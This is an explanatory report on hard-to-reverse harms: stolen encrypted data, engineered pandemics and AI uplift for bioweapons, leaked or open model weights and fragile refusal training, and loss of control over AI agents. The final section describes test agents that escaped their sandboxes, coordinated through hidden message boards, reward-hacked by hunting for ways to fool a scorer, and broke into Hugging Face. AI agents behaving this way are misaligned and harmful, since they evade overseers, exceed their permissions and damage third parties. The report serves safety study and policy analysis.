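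Breaking encryption exposes old secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The owner may never learn that a copy exists. Stronger encryption can protect new messages and the owner's own files, but not copies that have already been taken.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. Data is at risk if

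x + y > z

where x is how long it must stay secret, y is how long the owner needs to change the encryption, and z is the time until someone can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, needs five years to upgrade, and has 15 years before its present encryption fails. A spy could read records copied today ten years too early. Records copied just before the upgrade would be exposed 15 years too early.

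Recent work by AI companies has made z harder to guess. On 2 December 2026, in a joint statement published by the NSA, three US agencies announced that these companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Officials have not revealed what the companies found. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Prince told administrators to assume the discoveries could affect RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, which help protect web traffic, private messages and online banking. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but they too advise businesses to upgrade quickly.

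A presidential order from June 2026 requires the most important US systems to adopt quantum-resistant methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish the whole change. The NSA now wants operators of national security systems to move faster. The new methods may also need to be replaced one day. Days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. Anthropic said the attack had no practical effect on today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore measures an organisation's readiness by how easily it can change its encryption, rather than by its confidence in any one algorithm.

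Once adversaries hold copies of files, the owners can only make the contents less useful before anyone reads them. They can relocate an informant whom the files identify, for instance, but they can do nothing similar for a medical history.

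## Why would an engineered pandemic be hard to contain?

An engineered pandemic would start with a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) that someone had altered or built, and that escaped or was released on purpose. People may pass on an infectious disease for days before anyone, including them, knows they have it, whereas a technician can disconnect a computer as soon as someone finds an intruder on it. Whether health workers could contain the pandemic would depend largely on a few quantities that epidemiologists already measure in natural outbreaks.

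### When isolating the sick is enough

- **R0**, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions.
- **The generation time** is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.
- **θ** (theta) is the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms, either because they have not fallen ill yet or because they never will.

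How fast an outbreak grows depends on how many people each patient infects and how soon. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (2020) that each early COVID-19 patient in China infected two others, after five days on average. Infections therefore doubled about every five days.

The third limits what health workers can achieve by isolating the sick. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, imagined that every patient is perfectly isolated the moment symptoms begin. Each patient then causes only the infections that happen without symptoms, which is R0 × θ on average. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below one, so the condition for containment is

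θ < 1/R0

If R0 is 3, isolating people with symptoms can contain an outbreak only if θ, the share of transmission that happens without symptoms, is less than a third. In practice, isolation prevents only a share ε of the transmission from people with symptoms, so each patient infects an average of R0 × (1 − ε + εθ) others.

SARS, which spread to several countries in 2003, met the condition easily. Fraser and colleagues put its R0 in Hong Kong at 2 to 4 and θ below 11 per cent. Patients seem to have been most infectious five to ten days after they fell ill, when many were already in hospital. With an R0 of 3 and a θ of 11 per cent, each patient infects an average of 0.6 others if isolation is 90 per cent effective. At 75 per cent the average is almost exactly one, so hospitals had limited room for error.

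COVID-19 probably failed the condition that θ, the share of transmission from people without symptoms, be below 1/R0. *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19* pooled 81 articles and found an average R0 of 2.66, which puts the limit for θ at 38 per cent. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* (Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues, 2021) estimated θ at 59 per cent, with about 35 percentage points from people who later developed symptoms and 24 from people who never did.

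| Outbreak | R0 | Highest θ that isolation can handle | Estimated θ | New infections per patient under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Hong Kong | 2 to 4 | 25 to 50 per cent | Below 11 per cent | Below 0.44 |
| COVID-19, pooled R0 and Johansson's θ | 2.66 | 38 per cent | 59 per cent | 1.57 |
| COVID-19 in China, Ferretti's estimates | 2.0 | 50 per cent | 62 per cent | 1.24 |

Johansson and colleagues say their model, which is simple and uses assumed inputs, lacks quantitative precision. Most of their scenarios gave a θ of at least 50 per cent, but the most favourable gave just over 25 per cent, low enough that perfect isolation could have contained the spread. Ferretti and colleagues also counted infections from contaminated surroundings in θ.

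The difference in θ (the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms) between SARS and COVID-19 mattered more than how deadly each disease was. In studies collected by Ward, Gressani and colleagues in *The epidemiology of pathogens with pandemic potential*, SARS killed about one in ten patients, while COVID-19 killed roughly 3 per cent of patients with confirmed cases in the first wave. Yet SARS killed only about 800 people before health workers contained it.

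An outbreak that fails the condition can still be contained by other means. Health workers can trace a patient's contacts and quarantine them before they fall ill, and use mass testing to find infected people who feel well. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb and list many other factors, such as where an outbreak starts and how distinctive its symptoms are. They also point out that Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China pursued elimination of COVID-19. These countries relied on much more disruptive measures than isolating the sick, including border controls.

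Contact tracing works less well when the generation time is short, because contacts may have infected others before tracers reach them. But a long generation time doesn't guarantee that an outbreak can be contained. HIV spreads slowly, and its R0 in the general population is fairly low, but Fraser and colleagues estimated that more than 80 per cent of its transmission happens before symptoms or without them. They concluded that isolation and tracing would have done little to stop it early on. By the time doctors first described AIDS in 1981, the virus had been spreading for decades.

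### How long detection takes

Health officials usually learn of an outbreak through clinical reporting. A patient sees a doctor, who suspects something unusual and sends a sample to a laboratory, which reports the result. This can fail at any step, for instance if the illness looks like flu or the laboratory tests only for familiar diseases. In West Africa, Ebola went unidentified for about three months after the first case in December 2013.

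The non-profit Resolve to Save Lives has developed a target for responding to outbreaks faster. As *The 7-1-7 target* explains, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within one more day, and have the first control measures in place seven days later. By August 2026, half the world's countries had adopted the target or were moving towards it, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How 7‑1‑7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

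Many outbreaks still miss the 7-1-7 targets for detection, notification and response. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* covers 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases in 12 countries. Officials detected 73 per cent of them and reported 78 per cent in time, but did less well on response. In Tanzania, the weak point was detection. AFENET's *Strengthening outbreak detection and response in Tanzania* reports a median detection time of 4.5 days, but a quarter of events took nine days or more to detect, and only 43 per cent met all three targets.

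Speed seems to save lives. An Ebola outbreak in Uganda killed 55 people in 2022, and a later one killed four. Tom Frieden, in *Epidemics Aren't Inevitable*, credits faster detection and response. He runs the organisation that developed the target, and the two outbreaks can differ for other reasons, but his explanation is consistent with exponential growth. Most of these figures are for diseases that doctors already know, so results for a new pathogen would probably be worse.

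Testing sewage can detect an outbreak before patients reach a doctor, because infected people shed traces of many pathogens. Routine tests, which cover more than 100 million people in the US, look for a list of known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in the sample, so it could reveal a pathogen that nobody had thought to look for. Few cities do this regularly, and it is expensive because nearly all of the material comes from harmless organisms.

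Sewage monitoring can also be slow. Suppose a programme can recognise a new virus only once one person in a thousand has caught it. In a city of 4 million, that means 4,000 infections, or about 12 doublings from the first. At the rate COVID-19 first spread in China, this takes 60 days, plus the time to process the sample. Clinics would notice a severe illness much sooner, so sewage monitoring is most valuable for diseases that spread without obvious symptoms.

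### Vaccines in 100 days

Regulators authorised the first well-tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The 100 Days Mission, backed by the G7 governments, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. A faster vaccine could have prevented nearly 800 million infections by the end of 2021 in lower-middle-income countries alone, according to modelling cited in *100 Days Mission* by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development.

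The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls this goal "not yet achievable in many areas". In 2025 the US closed a programme for better COVID-19 vaccines and a network of centres searching for antiviral drugs, and Britain, Germany and France cut funding too. Funding for treatments fell most steeply. The Secretariat also says the systems for starting a response quickly have not been tested enough. Its own mandate ends in March 2027.

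The table compares these delays with how fast COVID-19 spread before governments intervened. Cases doubled about every five days in China, and Pellis and colleagues found that they doubled about every three days in Europe.

| Time before an effective response | Growth if infections double every 5 days | Growth if they double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (the 7-1-7 target) | 8-fold | 32-fold |
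| 60 days (the sewage example) | About 4,000-fold | About a million-fold |
| 100 days (the vaccine goal) | About a million-fold | Enough to infect everyone, starting from one person |

No outbreak keeps spreading at its early rate for 100 days, but the figures show that the first 15 days matter most for containment. Even a vaccine that arrived on time would come too late to contain a fast outbreak, though it could prevent many later deaths. Until then, people would have to rely on distancing, masks and clean indoor air, which work even against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet.

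### What COVID-19 took and what came back

The World Health Organization estimates in *World Health Statistics 2026* that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than earlier trends would predict. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The gap consists of unrecorded COVID-19 deaths and deaths from other causes, including those of people whom hospitals could not treat.

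Much else recovered. Excess deaths fell from 10.4 million in 2021 to 3.3 million in 2023. Life expectancy had lost nearly a decade of progress, but by 2023 it was back to its 2019 level for women and only slightly below it overall. The world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020 but was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. Governments kept working, and courts and schools reopened.

Some of this recovery was incomplete. In the OECD's international tests, 15-year-olds' mathematics scores fell by 15 points between 2018 and 2022, the largest drop on record and roughly three quarters of a year of learning. Pupils can catch up, but many will have left school before they do. Societies recovered by adapting to the virus, which still circulates.

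By the definitions used here, society could recover from COVID-19, although the harm to its victims was irreversible. Its 22.1 million excess deaths are less than 3 per cent of the 800 million that Grey and Segerie use as their threshold for a catastrophe. People could also learn from the pandemic. Governments adopted a WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but were still negotiating its rules for sharing pathogen samples in January 2026. Cuts to vaccine and drug research suggest that people are already forgetting some of the lessons.

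### What a deliberate release could change

A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, where responders can concentrate their people and supplies, but an attacker could start one in several places. Starting with eight clusters instead of one would put the outbreak three doublings ahead. At the early Chinese rate of one doubling every five days, that is a 15-day lead, which is all the time the 7-1-7 target allows for detecting, reporting and mounting an early response to an outbreak. Responders would also have to divide their specialists between the clusters without knowing whether they had found them all, and countries that might have sent help could need it themselves.

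Attackers could also choose or alter a pathogen specifically to kill. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host does not in itself help them do so. Biology may limit what attackers could achieve, since a change that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one respect can weaken it in another. The pathogen would also keep evolving after its release. It might become milder, but it could also become harder to control, as happened in Britain in late 2020 with the more transmissible Alpha variant.

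Disease can also disable the people who respond to it. Health workers made up about a fifth of all known SARS cases. WHO estimated that COVID-19 had killed between 80,000 and 180,000 health workers by May 2021. If a much deadlier disease spread among them, many would die and others might reasonably stay at home, so patients with treatable illnesses would die too. The danger grows if the people who run power stations, water systems and food deliveries also stop work. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that governments should stockpile protective equipment good enough to keep essential workers safe at work.

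### How much does AI help?

AI systems can answer difficult questions about laboratory work. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

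A good answer or plan does not show that a person can do the work. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helped 153 novices do the work in a real laboratory. Half could use AI systems and half had only the internet. They attempted harmless tasks that required skills relevant to making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

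This null result is weaker than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since.

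By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices without it. Together, these results suggest that the models of that time were better at conveying knowledge than manual skill. This is only partly reassuring, because a trained biologist already has the manual skill, so results from novices can't show how much AI would help an expert.

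There is less evidence on how AI affects experts, but specialised tools do extend what they can do. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked. They had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the model's training data. The same kinds of tools also help defenders. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says AI has improved vaccine design and disease surveillance, but warns that design tools could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

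Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, based on their tests, that the models would give novices meaningful help. Anthropic added filters that block certain biological questions and tightened security around the weights of Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High biological threshold to ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

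Acting on "could not rule out" makes sense for a harm this severe, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. But filters can also refuse legitimate researchers, and they don't work reliably. In the study of computer-based tasks, about 90 per cent of the participants using AI said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

### Mirror bacteria

The condition θ < 1/R0 assumes that people infect each other. Mirror bacteria, a proposed hazard that nobody has made, might spread without person-to-person transmission. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

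In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that the immune defences of humans, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them either. If mirror bacteria survived outdoors, they could persist in soil and water and infect many species, so isolating patients would not stop them. The scientists thought making them would take at least a decade and advised against trying.

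Much of this is uncertain. Mirror bacteria could not digest many ordinary nutrients, and it is unclear how well they would grow outside a laboratory. But researchers cannot settle the question by releasing some, because if the warning proved right, the release could not be undone. Mirror bacteria are therefore one of the clearest candidates for a single-shot harm, even though none have been created.

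### Past pandemics ended

Critics of pandemic fears can point out that societies have recovered from every past pandemic, including the Black Death. This record deserves a lot of weight because it includes societies with no vaccines, no antibiotics and no idea what caused the disease. A frightening disease also makes people stay at home, which slows its spread even without government orders.

However, many past pandemics ended or became milder largely because survivors had acquired immunity, after much of the damage was done, rather than because the disease was contained. The number of deaths also depended heavily on the pathogen, and nobody had chosen those pathogens for their ability to kill. Past pandemics are therefore better evidence that societies can recover from losses of that size than that an engineered pandemic would cause no greater losses.

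Modern societies can sequence a virus in days and make vaccines against it. But medieval Europe could still farm after the Black Death, whereas most people today no longer grow their own food, and cities depend on power and water systems that need skilled staff. Nobody knows how many people a modern city could lose before its basic services failed. COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent of the world's population, far too few to show where that limit lies.

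## Can stolen or published model weights be taken back?

Unlike a pathogen, which multiplies by itself, model weights spread when people copy them (or, in principle, when an AI system does). Copying is easy, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in just over three hours.

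Deleting most copies of a model achieves very little, because one surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again. Stolen money is different, since police who freeze 99 per cent of a stolen payment have saved nearly all of it. Suppose a thousand people each hold a copy of the model, and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one. On average ten copies would survive, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000. Even if every copy were deleted, nobody could tell that the last one was gone, as is also true of intimate images.

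### Hosted, stolen, leaked and released

Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights on computers they control, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, add filters, repair faults or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy that someone else holds.

| | Hosted | Stolen and kept secret | Leaked in public | Released openly |
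|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model as they like | The developer | The developer and the thief | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power |
| When the developer learns of the copies | Does not apply | Perhaps never | Usually within days | In advance |
| Can the developer monitor all use? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Only its own copy | Only its own copy | Only its own copy |

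A secret theft is the hardest to detect, but few people can use the model, and the thief has a reason to keep it from others. Public leaks and open releases are easy to detect and make the model available to everyone, but before an open release the developer can test the model and warn the people it might endanger.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can override even a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on data they supply. But the developer can stop this misuse by closing the service.

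### What the loss of control leads to

Once someone copies the weights, the developer permanently loses exclusive control of them. The harm depends on what people do with the weights. After LLaMA leaked in March 2023, programmers had it running on laptops within weeks. That July, Meta openly released a better successor, Llama 2, and the leaked files then hardly mattered to the company.

In about mid-2025, the Centre for Future Generations report *Beyond the binary* found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned that this was poor evidence about more capable ones. A year later, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, linked powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse.

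An irreversible release is not automatically a single-shot harm, because society can recover from most known AI-enabled harms. It could lead to one if, for example, the model helped someone build a pandemic pathogen. The developer would then have given that ability to everyone who ever obtains a copy.

### Protecting weights from theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

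| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach its highest security level. Companies have since adopted some of RAND's ideas. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels based on RAND's for particular dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. The company also limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights, which works well because the files are large. At ten megabits per second, a thief would need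 13 days to copy 1.4 terabytes, and staff might notice in that time. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to protect weights until they publish or securely delete them. It exempts models less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting exfiltration.

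Commercial models have already leaked. In October 2022 attackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American company, and its image-generating models soon appeared online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its language models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested that the person who had posted the files credit the company, rather than demanding their removal.

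Both leaks were discovered because someone published the files. Theft can take much longer to discover when the thief keeps the files private. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files about AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not catch him until December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He had not taken model weights, but a similar delay would give a thief a year and a half to use them.

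Even if a model's weights are secure, rivals can also copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its outputs. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models shows how long people who want a hosted model's abilities without safeguards have to wait for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure the gap in hacking ability. Broader estimates come from the Singapore Consensus, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) and Raschka's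 *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Source | Date | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues | July 2026 | Common benchmarks | 3 to 12 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
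| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

Raschka's figure is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model at the time. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the longer estimate is more reliable. All these comparisons also start from a closed model's public release, and as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

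Open models are becoming more dangerous even though the gap is stable. In tests on three new simulated networks, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched one that Anthropic had released in June. The gap had hardly changed since July, but people could now download a model that was much better at hacking.

### What can still limit the harm

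Large models need a lot of computing power, which delays misuse more than it prevents it. Storing Kimi K3's weights in working memory takes about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so hardly anyone can run it at home. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to be the main misusers of the largest models. But such a group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and less skilled people can then rent the computing power to run it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost US$46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and US$1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

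Legal action works best against people and companies that can be identified. In March 2023 Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading LLaMA, but the model's files remained on BitTorrent. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model, which could stop law-abiding companies from offering it, but a criminal with a copy would ignore the order.

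Defenders can strengthen likely targets in the time between the arrival of a powerful closed model and the release of an open one with similar abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model with similar abilities, in August, so the defenders had about four months to prepare.

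Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive them, which can show attackers where the flaws are. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases. The model turned them into working attacks for roughly US$1,000 each. These would have let an attacker read files on a victim's computer once the victim loaded a web page. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, but they cannot take back the knowledge of how to exploit that delay.

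Leaked and stolen models also become obsolete. Attackers prefer newer ones, and companies gradually fix the flaws that an old model can exploit. This protects only those who keep up with the fixes, because the old model keeps all its abilities. Obsolescence also doesn't help much where defences improve slowly. If a model released in 2026 could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it could probably still do so in 2036.

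### How well safeguards survive further training

Once the weights are public, people can bypass any filter that runs alongside the model, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. In the studies that Tse and colleagues review, a small number of harmful training examples could undo this training, and fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened it by accident.

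Methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge have also done poorly. They tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In one case, researchers recovered it by fine-tuning the model on ten unrelated examples.

Removing dangerous material before main training works better, because the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models this way without reducing their unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing biological material. But the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a request. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call data filtering currently the hardest safeguard to remove.

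### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a version of this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered through its own apps in October 2026, about two weeks before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot compared the results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

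| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 per cent |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, and Moonshot could not remove that skill without ruining the product.

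Moonshot met its own standard by releasing a model that does not beat DeepSeek's, which the uncut version would have done. But under that standard, the least cautious developer decides how much hacking ability everyone else may release.

It is also unclear how long the cuts will last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Moonshot therefore seems to have filtered only the post-training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start. A well-funded group might be able to supply the missing training itself.

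### The case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and do research that a hosted model does not allow, including some work on how models reason and how to make them safer. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection.

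Security teams benefit from open models too, because they can adapt them to their own systems and keep using them if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Open models also make it harder for a few companies or governments to control who may use AI.

Some of these benefits exist because the release is irreversible. AISI notes that a developer cannot change or discontinue an open model that people already rely on. This permanence lets both hospitals and criminals keep a model.

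A release is therefore not harmful merely because it can't be undone. Publishing a vaccine recipe can't be undone either. But a mistake is worse when it can't be undone, so a developer should be surer that the model is safe before releasing it. How sure depends on what the model can do and what people would lose without it. As in the earlier example of releasing or waiting, an irreversible release can still be the better choice if harm is unlikely enough.

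Defenders of open release often argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology already allows. If equally capable models are already free to download, one more adds little. This is a good argument about a single release but a weaker one about a series, because small increases compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10 per cent, each increase looks small, but all ten together multiply the risk by about 2.6.

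### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai. They want developers to judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it, rather than by how it behaves on release. They also recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because the developer can't control who uses it. The assessment places each model in one of three zones.

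| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts the model |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biology or hacking | Suspends or postpones the release |

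After release, websites that distribute models would take over some of the developer's role by checking users' identities and monitoring use. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so if one later turns out to belong in the red zone, society has to defend itself by other means.

The yellow zone is the most useful part, since it gives developers options between hosting a model forever and publishing it at once. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first let vetted security partners test, then opened to wider access before publishing the weights. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but their accounts are compatible, because a staged release gives defenders time to prepare without making the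 safeguards stronger once the weights are published.

The framework gives no figure for how much lower the limits for open models should be, and leaves developers to weigh a model's danger against society's resilience. But resilience varies between countries, and anyone in the world can download published weights. A developer that considers only its own country's defences could release a model that other countries cannot cope with.

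## Can people regain control of AI systems that have escaped it?

An AI agent that is already running can keep acting while people try to stop it, unlike leaked weights, which do nothing until someone runs them. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under this demanding definition, an agent's escape from a test is a serious incident but not a loss of control if the developer can stop the agent by ending the test.

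The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Some thought it implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

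Five months later, agents in an OpenAI test worked for days, escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

### How the agents came to work together

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they could install software from an internal store that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

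OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the software store, and an OpenAI team noticed late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the improvised message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. The leaders handling the problem did not realise how important the messages were, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

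A day later, agents found another way to leave messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments.

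Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They did not submit the flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

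Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Both explain the attack as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

### The attack on Hugging Face

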